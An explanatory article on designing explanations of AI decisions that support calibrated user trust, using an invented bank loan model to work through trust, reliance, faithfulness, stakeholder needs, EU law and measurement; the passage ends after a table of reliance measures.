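# Designing explanations of AI decisions to support calibrated user trust

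## What calibrated trust is and how an explanation can change it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that develops ways to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. Much of modern AI consists of statistical models, especially neural networks, whose calculations nobody can follow by reading them. Doctors, loan officers and intelligence analysts still have to decide, case by case, whether to act on these models' recommendations. One aim of XAI is calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as its reliability warrants. An explanation supports calibrated trust when it helps users tell good advice from bad. An explanation that only makes advice more convincing can do harm by persuading users to follow advice that is wrong.

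Calibrated trust was a goal before research on explaining AI decisions began. In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* reviewed work by engineers and psychologists who had long worried about autopilots and factory controllers. Some of the failures it describes came from too much trust. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills, however, trusted automation too little and rejected controllers that could have helped them. Greater trust would have helped only in the paper mills, so Lee and See told designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

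Calibrated trust became an aim of explainable AI (XAI) largely through a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that its goal was for end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. They imagined users asking, among other things, when the system fails and when to trust it. Research teams were to run experiments with and without explanations and to assess appropriate trust alongside satisfaction, understanding and task performance. However, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) found in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that many XAI studies assume explanations raise trust, and that much of the work focuses on people who trust too little and neglects those who trust too much.

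### The terms, at a bank

Take a bank where a model advises and a loan officer decides. The model reads an applicant's income, debts, payment history and employment, and recommends approval or refusal. The officer sees the recommendation, perhaps with an explanation beside it, and signs the decision. The advice is right if the model recommends approving someone who would repay, or refusing someone who would not. (The bank is invented, and so is every figure about it.)

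Lee and See define *trust* as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Here, it is the officer's attitude toward the model. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which also uses credit scoring as an example, that the officer can trust the model only if they see a possible loss, such as a borrower defaulting. The applicant faces a different risk, an undeserved refusal or interest rate. A volunteer who judges a trivial task with nothing at stake is not trusting anything in this sense, which is a problem for experiments that use such tasks to study trust.

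*Trustworthiness* is a property of the model, and means how reliable the model actually is for a given task under given conditions. A model may be excellent on salaried applicants in a steady economy and poor on the self-employed in a recession. It may also predict defaults well while treating two groups of applicants unequally. Jacovi and colleagues therefore want any claim about trust to name a "contract", the specific behaviour that the user expects the system to maintain. For the loan officer, the contract is correct advice about repayment.

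*Reliance* is the officer's observable behavior, which is either following the recommendation or overruling it. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Lee and See place trust between a person's beliefs about a machine and the intention to use it, and they list other factors that can affect reliance, such as workload, lack of time and self-confidence. Operators with high self-confidence and little trust in the machine tend to work by hand. An officer may also distrust the model but follow it because overruling it means a page of paperwork. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) use a separate category, "inconsistency", for cases in which people choose to rely on the party they trust less.

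*Calibrated trust* is trust whose level matches the system's trustworthiness. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for calibrating trust while a system is running, defines the gap Δ as the estimate of human trust minus the estimate of machine trustworthiness. Trust is well calibrated when Δ is from −τ to τ, where τ is a chosen threshold. A gap above τ is over-trust, and one below −τ is under-trust. The threshold should be smaller where the risks are higher. If the officer expects the model to be right 95% of the time and it is right 80% of the time, the gap is 0.15, so with a threshold of 0.10 the officer over-trusts the model.

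*Appropriate reliance* is harder to achieve. It means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice because one can tell them apart. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. A careful study scores the two separately, with ratios such as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and measures trust with a questionnaire. Many studies are less careful. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) complain that researchers distinguish trust calibration from appropriate reliance in theory but measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI.

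Trust can match trustworthiness by accident. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who trusts a model because its screen looks good. Large budgets often produce both polished interfaces and accurate models, so this user may well end up with roughly the right amount of trust. They still call this trust unwarranted, because warranted trust is caused by the system's trustworthiness. They propose testing for warranted trust by measuring the user's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If trust does not change, the model's quality was not causing it. Some writers also use "calibrated" for this causal notion, but *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted. If a recession made the bank's model less accurate, an officer whose trust came from watching its results would grow wary, while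 one who liked the screen would carry on as before.

### Trust in the system and trust in one output

The officer's trust can match the model's overall accuracy and still be misplaced on many individual applications. Suppose the model is right on 80 of every 100 applications and the officer knows it, so trust in the system as a whole is calibrated. The officer follows 80 of the 100 recommendations and overrules 20, with no idea which ones are wrong. On average, the officer will follow 64 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones, and overrule 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones. That makes 68 good decisions, compared with 80 if the officer had followed every recommendation.

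Lee and See describe trust as having high *resolution* when differences in a machine's capability produce matching differences in trust, and high *specificity* when it attaches to a particular function or moment and not just to the machine in general. If an officer has 80% trust in every recommendation, that trust has low resolution and low specificity.

Jacovi and colleagues go further and argue that people do not really mean overall accuracy when they speak of trusting a model to be correct. They imagine a model that does no better than a coin toss overall but is right more often about some groups of applicants than others. For example, if half the applicants are salaried and half self-employed, and the model is right on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, its accuracy is 50%. The model's advice is useless to an officer who does not know this pattern, but an officer who does can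 follow it for salaried applicants, reverse it for the rest, and be right 90% of the time. An explanation can give officers this knowledge without any change to the model.

Researchers can ask about the two kinds of trust separately. Participants in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) rated their trust in the system and in each of fifteen predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.73 for the system and 0.70 for the predictions. These averages don't show whether participants gave their low ratings to the predictions that were wrong, which is what matters to the officer deciding on an application.

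An overall gain in appropriate reliance does not necessarily show that trust has become better calibrated. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). They followed right advice more often, which a general rise in trust would also produce.

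### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

One kind of explanation, a *feature attribution*, states how much each input contributed to the output, for example that high debt contributed most to this refusal and short employment a little. A *counterfactual explanation* states which change to the input would have changed the output, for example that the model would have recommended approval with £4,000 less debt. An *example-based explanation* shows the officer similar past applicants and their outcomes. All three can be *post-hoc*, meaning that a separate method computes them for a trained model that nobody can read directly. A *rule-based system* reasons from explicit rules and can display the ones it applied. A *neuro-symbolic system* uses neural networks to recognise symbols or concepts, such as a missed payment in a bank statement, and explicit rules to reason about them. Language models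 can also write out reasons in ordinary prose.

An explanation can be good in two senses. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what the user already believes, and so how convincing the user finds it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) show how easily an explanation can have one without the other. They describe a system with an added component, trained on textual explanations, that writes a reason for each decision. Its output will tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the system reached the decision. At the bank, such a component might attribute a refusal to "insufficient income relative to commitments" when the model had reacted to the applicant's postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where faithfulness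 has legal consequences. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that plausibility makes an explanation convincing whether or not the model was correct, and they regard pursuing it as an ethical issue.

The distinction matters because an explanation can raise trust in more than one way. The legitimate way is through what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, in which the user understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches the user's own idea of how such a decision should be made. (Extrinsic trust comes from results, as when a doctor earns it through a long record of correct diagnoses.) An explanation works just as well when it reveals bad reasoning and so leads to warranted distrust.

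An explanation can also change trust through its appearance. Lee and See review plenty of evidence that people respond to features with no obvious link to what a system can do. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. More realistic images led people to rely more on a system that helped them find targets, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. Similarly, a tidy bar chart of reasons beside a loan recommendation could make a loan officer trust the recommendation more, regardless of what the bars represent.

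### When an explanation helps with a single case

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the condition exactly. It is easiest to state in odds, which are the probability that the advice is right divided by the probability that it is wrong.

*odds that the advice is right, after seeing the explanation = odds before seeing it × (how often right advice comes with such an explanation ÷ how often wrong advice does)*

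The ratio in brackets is the explanation's *diagnostic value*. It measures how much explanations differ between when the advice is right and when it is wrong. If the ratio is 1, even a good-looking explanation should not change the officer's opinion of the advice. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the officer has learned.

Let the model be right 80% of the time, so that the odds start at 4 to 1. Let its explanation look sensible to the officer in 90% of the cases where the advice is right and in 60% of those where it is wrong. A sensible explanation then has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 and moves the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. An odd explanation has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 and moves the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Over 1,000 applications it comes out like this:

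| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Probability that the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation looks sensible | 720 | 120 | 86% |
| Explanation looks odd | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| All applications | 800 | 200 | 80% |

In this illustration, an odd explanation lowers the officer's confidence by 30 points, while a sensible one raises it by only 6. The bottom row is still 80% because explaining the advice did not improve it. Explanations therefore cannot justify more confidence in every case, because if some raise the probability above 80%, others must lower it below 80%.

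If the explanation looks sensible every time, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. The officer may well feel surer than before, but has no reason to. A designer who keeps adjusting explanations until users like them risks undermining calibrated trust without intending to mislead anyone, because the adjustments also make wrong advice look more plausible.

Faithfulness helps, since a flaw in the model's reasoning can show only if the explanation reflects that reasoning, but it does not guarantee a useful ratio. Suppose the model recommends a loan for an applicant with a steady job and no debts, who then loses the job a month later. The advice was wrong, but a faithful explanation would still look sensible because the model's reasons were good. An officer can hope to catch only the errors that come from bad reasoning, and only if the officer knows what a good reason looks like. Jacovi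 and colleagues make the same point about lay users, arguing that someone with no prior idea of how the task should go gains no intrinsic trust even from a model that is simple to read. A trainee who finds nearly every explanation sensible has a ratio close to 1, even if the same model and explanations serve a senior colleague well.

Whether a changed probability leads to better decisions also depends on the officer's own judgement. Suppose the officer follows the advice when the explanation looks sensible and decides alone when it looks odd. If the officer is right on 70% of the 160 odd-looking applications, that adds 112 good decisions to the 720 from following the advice. The total is 832, compared with 800 for an officer who always follows the model. If the officer is right on only half of the odd-looking applications, the gain disappears. An officer who would be right 90% of the time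 on either kind of application does best to ignore the model's advice, because it is right only 86% of the time even when the explanation looks sensible.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) develops the general theory. It treats an explanation as a signal that turns a prior probability into a posterior one, and values the signal by how much it improves the expected payoff of the best available decision. One of its results is that a perfectly rational decision-maker who already has the model's inputs and prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is a function of those two things and adds no information. Real decision-makers, such as an officer reading a file, do not extract everything the information contains, and an explanation can improve their decisions only by making up for that.

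Guo and colleagues also used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate how much information different explanations convey on their own for a decision about an invasive procedure. They compared two well-known feature-attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, with examples showing the most similar patient who had received either the same prediction or a different one. The examples carried more information about the patient's true condition than the attributions did, but all four types of explanation left out most of the information in the patient's own data. These estimates assume an ideal reader and don't show how real doctors would have used the explanations.

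The arithmetic also works only if someone can find out which advice was right. Benk and Sokol think that researchers studying trust calibration assume this far too often, along with a fixed list of options and goals. In their example, a hiker in fog asks a tool for directions, and it correctly recommends the shorter path. The path has no trees, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is hurt. The hiker was right to believe the tool about distance but had asked it the wrong question. Benk and Sokol accept calibration as a useful aim for well-defined problems. Lending is closer to those than hiking in a storm is, because borrowers either repay or default. Even so, a bank does not normally learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it can check the model's advice directly only on the loans it made. A loan officer may also be able to offer a smaller loan or ask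 for a guarantor, options that a recommendation to approve or refuse leaves out.

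## Identifying who needs an explanation and how far each should trust

People other than the loan officer also have to make decisions about the bank's model. A refused applicant decides whether to dispute the refusal, an auditor decides whether to approve the model, and a regulator decides whether to investigate the bank. These people know different things and lose different amounts when the model is wrong, so an explanation that helps one of them may be useless to another. Designers can identify these differences with a stakeholder analysis before they build anything.

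### A stakeholder analysis for the bank

A stakeholder is anyone who uses the system, answers for it or lives with its decisions. The analysis takes five steps.

1. List the people the system affects, including those who never see it.
2. Write down the decision each of them takes. "Understand the model" is not a decision, but "approve, refuse or ask for more documents" is.
3. Write down the question each needs answered to take that decision well, in the words they would use.
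4. Note what each can check with the time, data and knowledge they have.
5. Estimate what it costs to accept a wrong output and to reject a right one, and note who pays.

The second and third steps need interviews. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) cites earlier work suggesting that data scientists should ask stakeholders what they want to achieve, since it may be hard to discuss explanation techniques with them directly. A loan officer may have no preference between a feature attribution and a counterfactual, but can describe the last recommendation that puzzled them and what they did about it.

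For the bank, the result might look like this:

| | Decision | Question | Can check | Cost of too much trust | Cost of too little trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Approve, refuse or investigate one application | Is this recommendation right? | The applicant's documents, and the model's reasons against experience | A default, or a good customer refused | Wasted time, and good advice overruled |
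| Applicant | Accept the decision, correct the data, dispute it or reapply | Why was I refused, and what would change that? | Their own data and circumstances | An undeserved refusal stands | Time lost on a hopeless dispute |
| Internal auditor | Sign off the model or send it back | Does it work for every group, and do officers use it properly? | Past recommendations, decisions and repayments | A systematic fault stays in use | A sound model sits idle |
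| Developer | Release, retrain or repair the model | Where does it fail, and why? | Code, training data and test results | A fault reaches customers | Effort goes into faults that do not exist |
| Regulator | Accept the bank's evidence, investigate or order changes | Does the bank obey the law, and can it prove it? | Complaints, and records the bank must hand over | Unlawful lending continues | Needless expense for banks and borrowers |

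The officer needs trust with high resolution because they judge one recommendation at a time. The auditor needs an accurate view of the model's record on whole groups of applicants and learns little from one well-explained case. The applicant does not have to trust the model, because nobody asks them to act on its advice.

### What the published schemes add

Researchers have proposed several ways to sort stakeholders, and each exposes a different weakness in a table like this one.

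The table above leaves some people out. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines six roles: creators, who build or own the system; operators, who feed it data and receive its output; executors, who make decisions informed by it; decision-subjects, whom those decisions affect; data-subjects, whose personal data was used to train it; and examiners, who audit or investigate it. One person can hold several roles. In the paper's loan example, customer-facing staff are only operators, because more senior employees have already decided how a score turns into a decision. The table omits these senior employees. If they have ordered staff to refuse every applicant above a certain risk score, their trust in the model determines how far the bank relies on it, and an explanation on the officer's screen won't change that.

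Past applicants, the data-subjects, are missing too. They may want the bank to delete their records, and may not realise that deletion won't change how a neural network behaves until someone retrains it. Tomsett and colleagues also use roles to find conflicts. An applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender worries that applicants who know will game the system. An explanation that the bank generates for an examiner's investigation should be identical to the one it would have given at the time, so the bank has to store its explanations or keep old versions of the model.

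The people within one row may also have little in common. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that role schemes confuse what people know with what they need. The role of model "consumer", for example, could cover both a doctor and a patient. They classify knowledge as formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (learned from life), and by whether it concerns machine learning, the data or the *milieu*, meaning the physical and social surroundings. If a model recommends refusing a loan because of "irregular income", a trainee loan officer may find the reason sensible, while an officer with twenty years in a farming town knows that farmers are often paid once a year. Suresh and colleagues also use loans to illustrate the milieu. They would call an explanation incomplete if it described skewed data without the history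 behind it, such as redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

"Beyond Expertise and Roles" lists people's needs separately from their knowledge. It divides needs into two long-term goals (understanding and trust), seven objectives, such as improving a model or justifying a decision, and five tasks, such as assessing the reliability of one prediction. This helps identify needs that people in different roles share. Lawyers and activists may want to contest a decision as much as the person it affects does, and someone with no technical training may be the first to notice an error. The drawback is that there are too many combinations for a design team to interview people in each one. A practical compromise is to start with roles and split a role only when people in it would read the same explanation differently.

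Neither scheme describes how an explanation is supposed to satisfy a need, but *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) does. It starts from stakeholders' interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands, which it calls *desiderata*. The stakeholders fall into five classes, which *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists as users, developers, affected parties, deployers (organisations that put a system to use, such as the bank) and regulators. As *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarises the model, an explanation method provides information, the information helps a stakeholder understand, and the understanding affects whether a desideratum is satisfied. Either step can fail. An officer may be unable to read an accurate bar chart, or may understand why the model mistreats self-employed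 applicants but have no power to change it.

Langer and colleagues also divide each desideratum into a substantial facet (whether the system has the property) and an epistemic facet (whether the stakeholder can tell). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for the construction industry, gives the example of a site manager who can assess whether a system's output is accurate and reliable. Calibrated trust depends on the epistemic facet, so an officer's trust can be calibrated even when the model is poor.

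A designer still needs a testable version of "can tell". *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts a definition under which members of a target group understand something if they have one or more relevant abilities. A designer could therefore replace "officers understand the model" with "officers can pick out the applications on which the model is likely to be wrong".

### The question bank

The third step, writing down each person's question, is the hardest to do from a blank page. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, made a bank of prototypical questions for the purpose, in nine categories, and matched most of them to methods that could answer them. Applied to the loan model, the categories give questions like these:

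| Category | Question at the bank | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did the model learn from? | A description of the training data |
| Output | What does this score mean, and what should I do with it? | Guidance on using the output |
| Performance | How often is it wrong, and about whom? | Error rates and known limits |
| How | What does it generally look for? | Overall feature weights, or rules that approximate the model |
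| Why | Why did it recommend refusing this applicant? | A feature attribution, or similar past cases |
| Why not | Why did it not recommend approval? | A counterfactual explanation |
| What if | What if the applicant asked for less? | A display of how the output changes with an input |
| How to be that | What would have to change for approval? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | How far could income fall before approval became refusal? | The rule that this application satisfies |

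They tested the bank by interviewing 20 design practitioners from IBM, who described what users of their products wanted to know. The nine categories covered 124 of the 170 user questions collected. Another 22 were too specific to one product to generalise. The remaining 24 concerned matters such as how the system changes over time, how other people have fared with it and what a term means. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) later proposed that teams use the same user questions throughout a project to choose a technique, design the screen and evaluate the result.

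The practitioners often ranked "why" questions at the top and questions about performance near the bottom, partly because they thought users without a technical background would struggle with accuracy figures. This ranking is a poor guide to calibrated trust, though it suits a designer who wants to satisfy curiosity. An officer who does not know that the model is right 80% of the time has no initial estimate of its reliability to adjust after reading an explanation. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the practitioners all worked for one company and spoke on users' behalf.

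Applicants may also ask about things outside the nine categories. *Information That Matters* (2024), which examines the information needs of people affected by algorithmic decisions, distinguishes questions about technical details, functional relations and the social setting of the system. A refused applicant might ask how the model calculates the score, what it uses the postcode for, or who decided to use a model for these decisions. The question bank barely covers questions of the last kind.

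People also need to understand the input features an explanation mentions. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) draws on earlier studies to argue that stakeholders want to know how a feature relates to the outcome, how it is measured and what values it can take. It turns these needs into questionnaire items such as "I can easily understand this feature". The attribution "credit utilisation 0.82 raised the risk" is of little use to an applicant who does not know that utilisation is the share of available credit they have used, or whether 0.82 is high.

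### What the users of a bird app wanted

Lists of questions show what people might ask, but not what they do when a real system answers. In *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 active users of Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Most thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten, and they trusted it, partly because they respected its maker, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology.

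They still did not accept every identification. Some were more sceptical when the app named a species that was rare in the area, or one of the small brown birds that even experts confuse. They compared their photos with reference photos, or looked for a bird that the app had identified only by sound. Four participants disregarded identifications that they could not verify. Three others, who knew little about birds, could not judge individual identifications or the app's overall accuracy. One of them said "As far as I know, it's been perfect", and added that they did not know enough to notice mistakes. A new loan officer may be in the same position, which is why the stakeholder analysis covers what each person can check.

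Higher stakes changed participants' decisions about the same app. The interviewers asked whether they would recommend the app to a vet who needed to identify a sick bird before treating it. Some would not, and one thought the developers had probably not trained the app on sick birds. Another participant would use it to narrow down the possibilities, then triple-check the answer.

*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) reports what participants in the same interviews wanted from explanations. In a survey based on the question bank, they were curious about almost everything, but many said they would not go far out of their way to find the answers. A designer who only gives users a list of questions will therefore overestimate demand. When discussing how they used the app, all the participants wanted practical information, such as when it tends to fail or which part of a recording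 contained the bird. Eight wanted to see the app's confidence in its answer. The IBM practitioners had repeatedly dismissed confidence scores as too hard for users to act on, so asking only designers what users need can give the wrong answer.

The researchers then showed participants four kinds of mock-up explanation. Fourteen favoured one that matched parts of their photo to parts of typical photos of the species, much as birders teach each other. Fourteen said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds, and seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach beginners a mistake. These are stated intentions from keen users of a low-stakes app. The researchers did not measure whether participants accepted right identifications more often than wrong ones, so the interviews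 are better evidence of what people try to check than of whether their checking works.

### Turning costs into a target

The costs in the stakeholder analysis can tell the officer when a recommendation is safe enough to accept without further work. Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is right, *c* the cost of checking it and *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches. Assume for now that a check finds any error. Checking then costs *c* every time, while accepting without checking costs *L* whenever the advice is wrong, which averages (1 − *p*) × *L*. Accepting is cheaper only when (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *c*, which means:

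*p > 1 − c/L*

If a check costs £20 and an uncaught error costs £400, the officer should accept without checking only when the recommendation is more than 95% likely to be right. If the error costs £100, the threshold is 80%.

A recommendation that is 86% likely to be right deserves 86% trust whatever the stakes. The stakes determine whether 86% meets the threshold for acting on it.

This makes it possible to work out in advance whether an explanation could be useful. The bank's model is right 80% of the time overall. In the earlier illustration, it was right 86% of the time when its explanation looked sensible and 50% when it looked odd. If each error costs £100, the officer can accept the sensible-looking cases and check the odd ones. Over 1,000 applications, the 120 errors among the sensible-looking cases cost £12,000 and the 160 checks cost £3,200, a total of £15,200. Checking every application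 or accepting every one would cost £20,000.

When errors cost £400, the same policy would cost £51,200, so it would be cheaper for the officer to check every application for £20,000. A sensible-looking explanation would justify skipping a check only if it raised the odds from 4 to 1 to more than 19 to 1, which requires a diagnostic value above 4.75. This explanation's value is 1.5, so it cannot replace the check, though it might still help the officer decide where to look first.

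Real checks miss some errors, such as approving a loan to someone who later loses their job. If a check finds only a share *d* of errors, the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*dL*). With *d* at one half, the threshold for the £400 case drops from 95% to 90% because checking achieves less, even though the recommendation is no more trustworthy.

The choice of *L* also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a mistaken refusal costs the bank £100 in lost interest and the applicant another £300 because they must borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. If the bank counts only its own loss, officers can accept a recommendation to refuse at 80%. If it also counts the applicant's loss, officers need 95%. The formula cannot determine whose losses to count, but designers can at least make that choice openly by writing down who pays for each error.

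Auditors can apply the same rule to the whole model. If a full audit costs £50,000 and a hidden fault would cost £5 million, they should skip the audit only if they are more than 99% sure there is no such fault. An officer and an auditor can therefore agree about how good the model is and still be right to treat it differently.

### What European law requires

Banks do not always take applicants' losses into account, but European law gives applicants some rights of their own. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that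 she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far changes in her personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

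The words "actually applied" imply that a plausible but unfaithful explanation would not meet the Court's standard.

This right mainly concerns decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank whose officers approve every recommendation without reviewing it may therefore find it hard to claim an exemption on the grounds that a human decided.

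The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. Three of its articles bear directly on explanations:

- Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.
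- Article 86 gives people whom a decision significantly and adversely affects a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that a human takes on the basis of the output, but only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

Article 14 comes close to describing appropriate reliance, but while it requires that overseers be able to judge the output, it doesn't specify how often they must judge it correctly.

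The GDPR already applies, but the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit assessment and the later one to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on remedies, so a bank should take legal advice before assuming that it has until December 2027 to comply with it.

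### Explanations for relying and for contesting

Articles 14 and 86 serve people with different purposes. Suresh and colleagues distinguish the objective of deciding how to act on a model's output from that of contesting a decision. The officer reads an explanation before the decision and wants to know how likely the advice is to be right. The applicant reads one afterwards and wants to know which facts counted against them, whether those facts are true and whether the bank was entitled to use them.

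Some information helps both the officer and the applicant. Evidence that the model is unreliable for self-employed people gives an officer a reason to check and an applicant a reason to complain. But the two can also read the same explanation differently. Suppose the main reason given for a refusal is the applicant's £9,000 of existing debt. The officer finds this sensible and signs off on the refusal, but the applicant paid off the debt in March and sees the error at once. A bank that showed applicants the data before deciding would catch some mistakes that no explanation could reveal to its officers.

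An explanation meant to help someone contest a decision also has to cover more than the model. If the model recommended approval but the officer refused because a payslip looked forged, a faithful account of the model's output would not tell the applicant why they were refused. The letter has to include the officer's reason, so the bank has to record it.

The two kinds of explanation also need different tests. The officer's explanation should be tested on whether it leads to appropriate reliance on the AI, and the applicant's on whether it helps people with good grounds for a dispute find them. A bank that judged its refusal letters by how few people complained would favour letters that discourage justified complaints.

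## Measuring whether trust matches reliability

A bank that wants its officers to trust a model as far as it is reliable should decide how to measure whether they do before building any explanations. Designers tend to improve whatever they measure, so if they count how often officers accept recommendations, they may produce explanations that are merely persuasive. Choosing the measure after seeing the results is no better, because the same results can look like a success on one measure and a failure on another.

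Planning ahead also shows whether an experiment leaves room for explanations to help people outperform the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person who saw both answers would have done only slightly better than someone who always copied the AI. So no explanation could have made people and AI together much better than the AI alone.

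### Asking people how much they trust a system

Trust is an attitude, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask people about it. Researchers use anything from a single question to validated questionnaires such as the Human-Computer Trust (HCT) scale, which has items on a system's perceived reliability and technical competence. However, an average of 3.2 on a five-point scale doesn't show whether officers trust the model too much, because no point on the scale corresponds to being right 80% of the time. Asking officers how many of the next 100 recommendations they expect to be right is more useful, because the bank can compare their answers with the model's record.

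People's stated trust also only weakly predicts what they do. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people decided with an AI's help which university students were at risk of dropping out, then filled in a shortened HCT questionnaire. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with the share of AI suggestions they accepted, so differences in stated trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in that share. Researchers often want a correlation above 0.7, or at least above 0.5, before they treat two scales as measuring the same thing.

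*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation of 0.425 between stated reliance on an AI and following its advice, which still leaves about 82% of the variation unexplained. Participants who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it more. A low reliance score may therefore come from someone who checks carefully.

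The gap was wider when people could delegate a decision entirely. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to classify 20 mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Participants gained points for right answers and lost them for wrong ones, and could delegate any mushroom to an AI without seeing its answer. They delegated only 35% of the decisions, although almost nine in ten knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms. They misclassified 44.8% of the mushrooms they judged themselves, while the AI misclassified 19.7% of those they delegated. Yet by the end, most participants said they tended to trust the AI.

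Timing may explain part of this mismatch. Participants learned the result of each decision immediately, so their final rating reflected experience they did not have when they began. Even so, researchers who had collected only the final ratings would have missed a good deal of under-reliance.

### Counting what people do with the advice

Suppose the bank tests its model on 200 past applications whose outcomes it knows. Officers judge each application alone, see the model's recommendation, and then make a final decision. One group sees only the recommendation, and a second group also sees an explanation. Before they see any advice, both groups do equally well:

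| | Officer right at first | Officer wrong at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 112 | 48 | 160 |
| Model wrong | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

There are only two possible answers, so the officer and the model agree on 124 applications (112 + 12) and disagree on 76. To keep the example simple, officers never change an answer that the model agrees with.

Without explanations, officers switch to the model's answer in 24 of the 48 cases where only the model is right, and hold firm in 21 of the 28 where only they are right. With explanations, they switch in 36 of the 48 and hold firm in 14 of the 28. The usual measures come out like this:

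| Measure | Calculation | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final decisions ÷ all decisions | 157/200 = 78.5% | 162/200 = 81% |
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 155/200 = 77.5% | 174/200 = 87% |
| Switching rate | Switches to the model's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 31/76 = 41% | 50/76 = 66% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 19/40 = 47.5% | 26/40 = 65% |
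| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 24/160 = 15% | 12/160 = 7.5% |
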